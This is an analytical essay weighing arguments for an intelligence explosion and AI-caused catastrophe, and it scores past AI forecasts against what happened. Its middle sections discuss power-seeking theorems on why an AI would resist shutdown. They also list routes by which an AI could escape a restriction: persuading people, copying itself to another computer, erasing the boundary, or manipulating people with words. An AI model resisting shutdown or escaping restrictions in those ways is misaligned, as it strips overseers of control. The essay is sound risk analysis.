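I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. He also wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but that requires another premise, that the improvements don't keep shrinking. The machine might design a successor that is only slightly better, and the successor might manage an even smaller improvement. The argument doesn't imply catastrophe either, because it doesn't establish whether people could control the machine. Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He added that it would be the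 last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

### Chalmers and the missing premise

The philosopher David Chalmers supplied what Good had left out. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His version of the argument has three premises:

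1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Every premise of Chalmers's argument holds only "absent defeaters". A critic who had heard him present it complained on the website of IEET, a think tank, that this meant absent anything that might get in the way. The written version defines a defeater more narrowly, as something that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. If researchers tried hard, nobody stopped them and progress still petered out, the argument would have failed. But "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so finding out could take centuries.

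Chalmers argues that human-level AI is achievable because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to do it faster. The step to AI+ depends on whether the method that gets us to human level is "extendible", meaning easy to improve. Biological reproduction isn't extendible, since getting better at reproducing doesn't make the children more intelligent. Brain simulation isn't either, since a more accurate simulation wouldn't be smarter. But programmers can improve almost any program, and Chalmers expects that learning algorithms can be improved too.

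Good's argument for the step from AI+ to AI++ relies on the claim that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its creator, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain is only about 21%, even after infinitely many generations. In both sequences every machine designs a better one, as Good predicted, but only the first is an intelligence explosion.

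Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He answers that small differences in ability can have large effects, and his example is that Turing helped give us the computer while an average person designs nothing important. This is rather thin evidence, because it compares people working on problems that humans could solve, and the thesis is about machines working on harder ones. In his later reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the thesis. Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion, but he also calls the returns from reinvesting intelligence an open problem.

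The argument does not depend on intelligence being a single thing. Chalmers shows that it works for any ability if having more of it makes a system better at creating systems that have it, and he suggests programming. But an explosion in programming skill might not bring equal skill at running experiments or winning wars. Chalmers thinks enough abilities would rise together to make the explosion interesting, though he calls this an open question.

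### Thorstad on growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level, but doubts that its intelligence would then grow fast enough, for long enough, to leave humans far behind. Exponential growth may not be enough for that. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even doubling every two years, it would take twenty. Many models of an explosion therefore use hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a definite date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

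Growth like this rarely lasts. A 1960 model implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. The model fit past data reasonably well, but growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad concludes that nobody can establish an explosion by extending a curve, however steep it has been so far. He considers sustained growth of this kind an extraordinary claim, meaning one with a low prior probability, so he thinks its proponents need extraordinary evidence.

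He also argues that progress could slow because good ideas get harder to find once researchers have made the easier discoveries. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. The capacity of computer chips doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because companies devoted far more people and money to the work as research productivity in the industry fell eighteenfold.

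One decent reply to Thorstad is that some proponents of the explosion claim assert less than he attacks. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), writing from MIRI, claim only that human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Chalmers allows decades. Thorstad describes growth that takes twenty years to reach a thousandfold increase, which would be fast enough for Chalmers and would still be among the most important events in history. Thorstad's objection is much stronger against Bostrom's figure of 18 months.

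The chip example can also support the case for an intelligence explosion. At one doubling every two years, there were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, and by the end each one took eighteen times as much research as at the start. Each doubling therefore took roughly 14% more research than the one before. The industry had to hire more people to do that research, but if AI systems did it, each more capable generation would add to the research effort. If each doubling of capability added more than 14% to that effort, the doublings would come faster and faster, even though ideas were getting harder to find. But progress in AI may get harder much more quickly than progress in chips did, and cleverer researchers don't automatically get more computers to run experiments on. Whether an explosion happens despite diminishing returns depends on whether research effort grows faster than the amount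 of research each doubling requires.

### A model with one equation

A simple equation covers all these cases. Let I be the capability of AI systems, with I = 1 today, and let t be time in years:

dI/dt = kIʳ

The left side is the speed at which capability grows, and k sets the initial speed. The exponent r measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. If r = 1, each doubling takes as long as the last, because the extra research effort exactly cancels the extra difficulty. If r is below 1, doublings take longer and longer. If it is above 1, they come faster and faster, and the equation gives an infinite value at a finite date. For r other than 1, the solution is

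I(t) = [1 + (1 − r)kt]^(1/(1 − r))

and for r = 1 it is the ordinary exponential, e^(kt). With k = 0.5 per year, the values are:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 3.1 | 4 |
| r = 1 | 1.65 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| r = 1.5 | 1.78 | 4 | 16 | unbounded |

After four years, AI capability has either quadrupled or become infinite, depending on the model. But after one year, the highest prediction is less than 15% above the lowest, and nobody can measure AI capability accurately enough to tell them apart.

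In practice, an observer wouldn't know k either. Suppose we measure I = 1.65 after one year and choose k separately for each r to fit. The three curves then match exactly at the start and at year one, and differ by about 3% at six months. By year four they have reached 4.6, 7.4 and 75, and the steepest becomes infinite about six months later. So a year of smooth progress isn't enough to tell whether an explosion has begun. Further years of data help a lot if the equation is right, but the steepest curve allows only about three and a half more.

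The equation leaves out most of what people argue about. It treats capability as one number, though Chalmers notes that an argument for an explosion can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. It also keeps k fixed, although k depends on chips, electricity, money, laws and how long experiments take. While humans still do most of the research, the growth we observe mainly reflects human effort, so it may be weak evidence about r once AI systems take over that work.

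r also doesn't have to stay constant. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so in the r = 1.5 case something must slow growth down before year four. The curve passes 100 at about 3.6 years, and the dispute is about whether the slowdown comes before or after a point like that. The equation can't be used to settle this, because its users have to supply r. It does show which quantity to estimate, and why measurements of AI progress need to be much better than one might first think.

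### Why most aims might lead to the same behaviour

The catastrophe claim needs an argument about what AI systems would pursue, and the main theoretical one is instrumental convergence. A machine whose goal is to prove theorems, make money or cure a disease will do better with more resources, and will fail if somebody switches it off. Most goals therefore give a machine a reason to acquire resources and avoid being stopped, even though it values neither for its own sake. The Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, therefore attributed the danger to indifference, since an AI might have other uses for the scarce resources humans need to survive.

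*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) recounts that Steve Omohundro described this idea, Bostrom discussed it in *Superintelligence*, and Alexander Turner later formalised power-seeking mathematically. Such theorems rest on a counting argument. In a simple example, a machine is at a junction. If it turns left, somebody switches it off. If it turns right, it can go on to any one of three final states, A, B or C. The machine is given a random aim, which is a ranking of "off", A, B and C. "Off" comes top in a quarter of the possible rankings, so for the other three quarters the best plan is to turn right. With 99 final states on the right, 99% of rankings favour staying on, even though none of them was chosen to make the machine value survival.

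The general theorems assume that the machine's world has a finite number of states, that the machine plans optimally for its aim, and that it cares enough about the future for its later options to matter. They also assume that the options on one side include something like a copy of the options on the other. "Most aims" means most of the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different outcomes, with each way counted equally.

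But developers don't choose an AI's aims at random. If they train a system to stop when asked, they are trying to pick one of the quarter of rankings in which "off" comes top. They may fail, and training an AI to finish long tasks no matter what could favour the other rankings. The theorems don't model training, so we can't use them to predict which will happen. The theorems also don't show that a trained system has a fixed ranking of outcomes, or that it plans well enough to act on one. Even an AI that keeps its options open would have to do much more to overpower humanity. Turner proposed a stronger principle, which he called a conjecture, that aims which conflict with ours tend to make a catastrophic plan the best one.

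I think these arguments show only that if training produces a capable planner with aims that its developers did not choose and cannot predict, we should expect it to resist being switched off unless something specific prevents this. This result is useful, and it shifts the dispute to what training actually produces.

### Could a better model settle it?

The junction is easy to analyse because it contains so little, but it has no people in it, so it can't be used to study whether anyone would die. Kovarik and colleagues turn to theory because a direct experiment could be fatal, and they ask what a model would need to include for us to learn anything about extinction from it.

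The paper examines "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. It extends Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The paper takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true. Even if it is, it might not matter in practice, because it concerns unlimited optimisation and real AI may never come close to that.

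Kovarik and colleagues explain their method with an example about a rocket. Alice has built one and is sure that it will land on the Moon. Bob says that it will miss, because it is pointing at where the Moon is now, the Moon will move, and the rocket is too slow to get there first. They agree to settle the matter with a model. The model needs to represent the rocket's direction, the Moon's motion and the time the journey takes, but it doesn't have to be accurate. A diagram with a stationary Moon is useless for judging Bob's argument, however carefully it is drawn. Even a model that meets all three requirements may not be enough, since it could leave out the size of the Moon.

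They then do the same for an argument that extreme optimisation leads to extinction. Each step of the argument tells them something that an informative model must include:

| Step in the argument | What the model must include | An example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| People can't specify their values perfectly | Concepts such as "human" and "harm" that arise from simpler parts | A game with two moves labelled "help" and "harm" |
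| A badly specified goal gives an AI reason to disrupt its surroundings for resources | Surroundings that the AI can modify or dismantle almost anywhere | A virtual conference venue full of inert objects |
| Extreme disruption kills everyone, because people depend on their bodies and environment | Outcomes that represent human extinction | A boat race in which the worst result is a crash |
| A powerful enough AI can get round any restrictions | At least one way round them | A model of the Earth inside the game *Minecraft* |

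For the last row, the paper lists four ways around a restriction and illustrates them with a robot whose owners have told it to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade a human to act for it. It could build a helper or copy itself to a nearby computer. It could rub out the chalk. Or it could do something its owners never thought of, such as finding a sequence of words that makes people obey. A model must therefore include other agents that respond flexibly, an AI that can copy itself, restrictions that are part of the world the AI acts on, or possibilities the designer doesn't know about.

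Somebody must also have at least tried to represent reality, because results about an invented world prove nothing about ours. For a proof, a team of outstanding experts must also be able to find a strategy for the AI to pursue each goal and show rigorously that it is nearly the best. Some versions of poker meet this last condition. The real world meets every condition except this one, and so would a perfect simulation of it.

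Every requirement makes a model harder to solve, and none of the paper's examples of rich environments is solvable. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that any model good enough to judge the argument may be too complicated to analyse. Experiments may require ever more powerful AI, which would increase the danger if there is one. The risk of extinction could then be "invisible" to present scientific methods, whether or not it is real.

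The paper supports this suspicion with examples but does not prove that a solvable model is impossible. The rocket story gives some grounds for hope, because although Alice and Bob may live before the invention of calculus, somebody did eventually invent it. Researchers can also study the steps separately. For example, they can use the junction model to study the incentive to avoid shutdown, but not whether people can specify their values. They can even run experiments in models that are too complicated to solve. For now, proponents of the catastrophe claim are wrong to say that mathematics proves it, and sceptics are wrong to treat the lack of a proof as reassuring.

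### Multiplying the steps

Without a model of the whole process, people often fall back on multiplying estimates for the separate steps, as Bengio does. Joe Carlsmith did this in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, about the period up to 2070. Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, act and understand the world well enough to gain power | 65% |
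| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. By 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Slightly raising the first five figures, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, would double the original product, and hardly anyone could say what evidence distinguishes 40% from 46% on questions of this kind. The method is good for showing where people disagree, but the final figure is much less reliable than any single step.

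Some sceptics distrust any argument with this many steps. Yudkowsky has the opposite worry, that splitting an event into steps makes it look too improbable, and calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". Harms, a researcher at MIRI, accuses the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog of this fallacy. The blogger, who had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gave a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents. He gave a 70% chance that ordinary training aligns them, a 70% chance that better methods work if it doesn't, and a 60% chance that near-misses lead people to shut the systems down if those methods fail too. He also gave a 20% chance that the AI couldn't defeat humanity anyway. Catastrophe requires that people build the agents and that every protection fails, so on his estimates its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%.

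Yudkowsky's diagnosis has three parts. First, people don't revise the later probabilities enough when they assume the earlier stages have happened. In the blogger's case, if ordinary training has failed to align AI, we have learned that alignment is harder than he expected, so better methods should also look less promising. If the chances of better methods and of a timely shutdown each fell to 40%, his total would triple to 7.8%. Second, people forget that other routes can lead to the same outcome. Harms mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual loss of human influence, though the blogger gives misuse a separate 8%. Third, people are reluctant to give any step a probability near 0 or 1, so adding steps can make almost anything look unlikely.

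The blogger knew about the fallacy and replied that he had estimated each stage on the assumption that the earlier protections had failed. He contrasted this with the forecaster Nate Silver's argument that Donald Trump had to pass several stages to win, because a candidate who gets through the first three will probably get through the rest, but an AI that escapes ordinary training may well be caught later. He also pointed out that people make the reverse mistake of forgetting to multiply at all. Both points are correct. Saying that an estimate commits the multiple stage fallacy doesn't show that any particular number is too low, so Harms still has to argue about each stage, and he does.

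Harms shows that splitting the question can also inflate the estimate of danger. If we casually give humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each year of a century, the chance that it kills everyone by the end is 63%. So a person can push the answer in either direction by how they split the question, without realising it. Harms also objects to treating the chance that people never build superintelligence as a reason for optimism about what happens if they do. The blogger's first stage has no bearing on the book's conditional claim.

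Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, divide the question according to how humanity might survive. They start from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If we survive, at least one premise is false, and the paper describes four main ways this could happen:

- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, and AI never becomes powerful enough.
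- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying us.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Destruction requires all four stories to fail, so the paper multiplies the chances of each one failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives each story a 50% chance of succeeding arrives at a 6.25% chance of destruction. At 10% each, the chance of destruction is about 66%, and at 90% each it is one in ten thousand. These last two estimates differ by a factor of nine for each story, but by a factor of 6,561 for destruction. This helps explain how intelligent people can reach such different estimates of catastrophe without disagreeing wildly about any one story.

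Cappelen and colleagues think this arrangement puts the burden on sceptics of the catastrophe claim to say how we survive, and each answer has its own difficulty. A technical plateau has to hold despite heavy investment and the possibility that AI improves itself, and a ban has to last for thousands of years while every country has a reason to cheat. Alignment has to overcome conflicts over resources, and oversight has to stay reliable however powerful the systems become. Someone who sees an 80% chance that a plateau or a ban will prevent catastrophe still needs alignment or oversight to have more than a 75% chance of working if both fail, in order to keep the total risk below 5%.

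That is a fair challenge to anyone who puts the risk near zero. But shifting the burden of proof doesn't produce new evidence, and the arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's, since catastrophe still requires every step in a chain to go wrong. Yudkowsky's warning applies here too. Adding a fifth survival story with a 50% chance would lower the moderate estimate from 6.25% to about 3%, though nothing in the world had changed. The figures also aren't directly comparable, because Carlsmith's stops at 2070, while the survival stories cover a few thousand years and count a severe loss of human autonomy as destruction.

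The stories can also interfere with one another. In one of the paper's scenarios, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because no disaster occurs, nobody bans further research, and a more powerful AI destroys humanity in 2040. Here, better early oversight makes a ban less likely. Multiplying the four numbers doesn't correct for this, so anyone using them has to allow for it when estimating each one.

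## How past predictions have turned out

People have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. Checking these predictions is the closest anyone has come to testing claims about when such AI will arrive. But the record is easy to get wrong because believers and sceptics both repeat bad predictions without their original qualifications.

The 1956 Dartmouth workshop gave the field of artificial intelligence its name. In their plan for it, the organisers wrote that a carefully selected group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. That was probably too hopeful, but it was a much smaller claim than the promise legend attributes to them, of thinking machines by the end of the summer.

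### Simon, Minsky and Vinge

In 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. They also predicted that critics would find real aesthetic value in music written by a computer, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. None of the four predictions had come true by 1967. The chess prediction took 40 years instead of ten, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Simon went further in his 1965 book, *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, predicting that machines would be able "within twenty years" to do "any work a man can do", which they still cannot do.

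Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". Critics usually prefer to cite a 1970 *Life* magazine article that quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but Minsky said that the journalist, Brad Darrach, had misquoted him. Critics can rely instead on the 1967 prediction, which appeared in Minsky's own book and also failed, because a generation passed without the problem being substantially solved.

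Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted in 1993 that within thirty years people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence". The thirty years ended in 2023 without a superhuman intelligence, although the means to create one could exist before anyone does so. In the same essay, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The first statement can be read as a failed forecast, but the second remains open until the end of 2030.

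These men were probably more optimistic than their colleagues. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a collection of public statements, includes six from before 1980, and all six predicted a shorter wait than the collection's median of 30 years. The computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people in the 1970s, and most of them thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. So anyone who says that "the experts" of that time expected AI by 1985 is generalising from the most quotable ones. But Simon and Minsky were among the best AI researchers of their time, and their expertise evidently did not make them good at predicting when AI would advance.

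These failures give us a reason to distrust confident near-term predictions that rest on a researcher's own sense of how fast the field is moving, but they don't affect the claim that superintelligent AI is possible.

### Dreyfus and Brooks

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known sceptic of Simon's predictions. In his 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that no program of the time could play even amateur chess. He did lose to a program called Mac Hack in 1967, but the story that he had said no computer would ever play good chess is another legend.

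In 1965, Dreyfus forecast that AI would stall after its early successes. He thought that people recognise patterns and understand ambiguous sentences without following explicit rules, so programs made of explicit rules would not get far with such tasks. This held up well for decades, and much better than Simon's forecasts did. But Dreyfus also thought that a machine would need something like a human body and human needs to understand language as we do. AI systems without either now translate documents and hold long conversations. In his defence, these systems learn from examples and don't follow rules that programmers wrote, so they are not what he was attacking in 1965. By 1992, however, he also doubted that learning systems of this kind would generalise as people do.

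Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to run MIT's AI laboratory, has made his scepticism easier to check. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every January until 2050. Many of them say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, so they will be wrong if it happens sooner. For example, he predicted that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

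Brooks predicted that, before 2032, no driverless taxi service in a major American city would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked, even within a limited area. Waymo opened such a service to the public in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks stresses that staff can still help the cars remotely, but on a plain reading he was eight years too pessimistic. He was right, however, that driverless cars would spread much more slowly than car companies were promising in 2018.

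Brooks also predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He later counted large language models as fulfilling this prediction, which was generous because they are a form of deep learning. People on both sides tend to grade their own predictions leniently. Brooks's predictions about the most humanlike abilities can't be checked for decades, so his good record on cars is weak evidence about superintelligence.

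### Is AI always twenty years away?

Famous quotations are a poor sample of past predictions. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger sample of 257 predictions about AI, which two researchers had gathered from literature published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint when the predictor gave a range.

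The 95 predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. But 34 of them, about a third, fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. A cynical explanation is that people choose a date about twenty years away because it is close enough to make their work sound important but too distant for anyone to hold them to it.

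Another cynical theory is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on 55 predictions and found that only 12 gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts later found practically no correlation between people's ages and how long they expected to wait for AI.

The paper's most damaging finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, points out that the public spreadsheet has no column for whether somebody is an expert. Its "expert authority" category recorded how the person had arrived at the date, and had 62 entries, exactly the number of supposed experts in the paper. So an AI researcher who gave an argument could be counted as a non-expert, while Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was counted as an expert. Brooks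 and I. J. Good were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that they made an error.

Armstrong then recounted the predictions by occupation. In his table, "AGI researchers" are people working directly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across the board:

| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
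| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The people trying to build human-level AI are the most optimistic group. They may know more, or they may have chosen that work because they were already optimistic, and we can't tell which from these numbers. The groups are also small: in the version of the data that AI Impacts cleaned up, only 13 AGI researchers and 16 other AI researchers made predictions from 2000 onwards, with median dates of 2033 and 2051 respectively.

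AI Impacts also compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that survey respondents gave dates roughly a decade later, so the public record makes the field look more optimistic than it has been. This may be because people with exciting views are more likely to announce them.

The cluster suggests that people making predictions before 2012 had little information about how near AI was. Armstrong and Sotala had expected this, because experts get good at judgments when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody predicting human-level AI had ever found out. The median date in their collection was 2030, so about half of the predictions cannot be judged yet. The cluster does not show that AI will always be twenty years away, because people who have no idea how close something is can reasonably expect the same wait every year, just as the expected wait for a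 radioactive atom to decay never gets shorter.

### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to make predictions that people could check much sooner. Their scenario, *AI 2027*, published in April, describes AI progress in detail and includes figures for measures such as benchmark scores, revenue and computing power. In the scenario, AI systems take over coding and then AI research during 2027, which leads to superintelligence in about a year. In one of its two endings, misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

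*AI 2027* describes a scenario that its authors did not expect to happen in full. They considered 2027 the most likely year for the takeoff, but their median dates were later. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, co-author Eli Lifland said they had tried to choose the most likely option for the main points, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement, and then added details they knew were improbable. For example, they had to give the AI a particular aim, and he recalled thinking that the one they chose had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. Errors on the main points should therefore count against the forecast much more than errors in the details.

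The authors marked their predictions for 2025 the following February, in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each number, they estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario. Overall, they put it at about 65% of the predicted pace. These are some of the comparisons:

| | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
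| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| When the leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

In the scenario, the takeoff begins in January 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the 21 months become 32, so the takeoff would start near the end of 2027 and finish in mid-2029. The authors also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, which moved the start to mid-2028 and the finish to mid-2030.

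The figure of 65% depends on several choices. Averaging all the predictions gives 75%, but nearly half of them are about computing power, so the authors averaged by category. They also had two versions of their forecast for how long a task AI can complete. Actual progress kept pace with the version from their model, but was only 66% as fast as the version on the graph they had shared, which contained an error. A strict assessment would use the graph, because that's what readers saw.

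Some of the qualitative predictions were also too easy to deserve much credit. In the scenario, AI companies write documents setting out how their models should behave, but the authors admit that companies were already doing this when the scenario was published.

Outsiders have judged the AI 2027 scenario both more generously and more harshly than its forecasters have. *Checking in on AI-2027* concluded that the specific predictions for August 2025 came true in September. The scenario was only four months old in August, so a one-month delay means progress ran at about 80% of the predicted pace. That assessment is more generous than the forecasters' own. They report that the best SWE-bench score at the end of 2025 was 81%, still below the score they had predicted for that summer.

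Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the scenario with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He found that the scenario greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI could complete, and that the gap grew between June and October 2026. This error matters more for the claim of an intelligence explosion than a missed benchmark does, because such an explosion requires AI to do actual research.

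In July 2026 the authors gave a preliminary update of "more like 75%", and in August the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put the pace at 70–90%. However, they had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of these, for SWE-bench, was among their worst misses, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement came from faster progress. They acknowledged that the public cared less about AI than they had predicted, at least in the survey they had chosen, and that China had not yet merged its AI projects as it does in the scenario.

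The authors' predicted dates moved later during 2025 and had moved slightly earlier by August 2026, which is some defence against the charge that proponents of the timing claim only ever postpone. But since August, the authors have also said explicitly that their forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a government slowdown can't prove the forecasts wrong. That condition is reasonable, but somebody will have to judge whether any future delay was political or technical.

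Even if all of these predictions had come true, they would support only some of the scenario's claims. Revenue and benchmark scores are evidence about timing. The measure most relevant to the explosion claim is how much AI speeds up AI research, and it fell further behind the scenario's forecast than most of the others, partly because the scenario's starting estimate was too high. The predictions that models in 2025 would flatter their users and sometimes lie in contrived tests do little to test the catastrophe claim, because many people who expect no catastrophe would have predicted the same.

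### Superforecasters against experts

Few sceptics of AI 2027's timing claim published their own numbers for what it predicted, so there is little to compare its forecasts with. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had people with different views answer the same questions. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part in 2022, of whom 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. Participants worked through four stages over about four months, and the organisers rewarded them both for accuracy and for arguments that made other people more accurate.

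Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups badly underestimated AI. These are the average probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
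| AI's score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. This is evidence in the experts' favour, but much weaker than the roughly 65 to 1 we would get by multiplying the four ratios, because the results are not independent. They all depend on language models improving faster than people expected.

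The forecasts for climate technology are another reason for caution. The experts again expected more progress than the superforecasters did, but here, unlike on AI, they were less accurate. The median expert thought that a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 in 2024, and the median superforecaster thought $4.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The median forecasts were 600,000 tonnes from experts and 320,000 from superforecasters. Experts who were simply optimistic about whatever technology they worked on would produce the same pattern of results.

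Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple computer rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Because these rules project the past forward, they would miss an intelligence explosion. Their success is a good reason to start from the trend when forecasting, but it doesn't show that the trend can't break.

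The organisers had hoped to use people's short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run fears to trust. They found no significant correlation between people's accuracy and their beliefs about any long-run risk, so neither side can claim that the better forecasters agree with it. But many of the 38 questions were not about AI, so this is weak evidence about whether people who understand AI better are more or less worried about it.

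More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. His opinion is an odd criterion, but both groups agreed to it beforehand. The Forecasting Research Institute has since gathered a smaller group of worried and sceptical participants to look for further questions whose answers would change their minds.

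### Too fast or too slow?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts of the previous 18 months and reached a similar verdict on superforecasters, the tournament's favourites. They had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers had also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd says you would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. He says he underestimated progress too, but this admission also supports the case he made in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

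You could easily get the opposite impression from the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that tracks 12 famous predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five, and four of them had failed:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on AI making radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on AI writing 90% of code by 2025.
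- Elon Musk, on AI being smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025.

Much of this conflict arises because the two sources judge predictions differently. The website counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a failure, while Todd counts it as only slightly optimistic. Altman's prediction is also vague enough to be judged right or wrong. The AI Futures Project judged AI 2027 fairly accurate in predicting that coding agents would work "more like employees" in 2025. We can't learn much about other people's forecasts from these five, which were chosen because they attracted attention.

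Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) found three of the essay's major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fade away. The scorecard also states what evidence would change each verdict, which too few assessments do.

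Even forecasters who take AI seriously can also underestimate how fast it will progress. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions that its author made in January. By early March, her forecast for the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time already looked too low. By the summer, she thought she had also been wrong to predict that AI couldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but that case turned out to be ambiguous.

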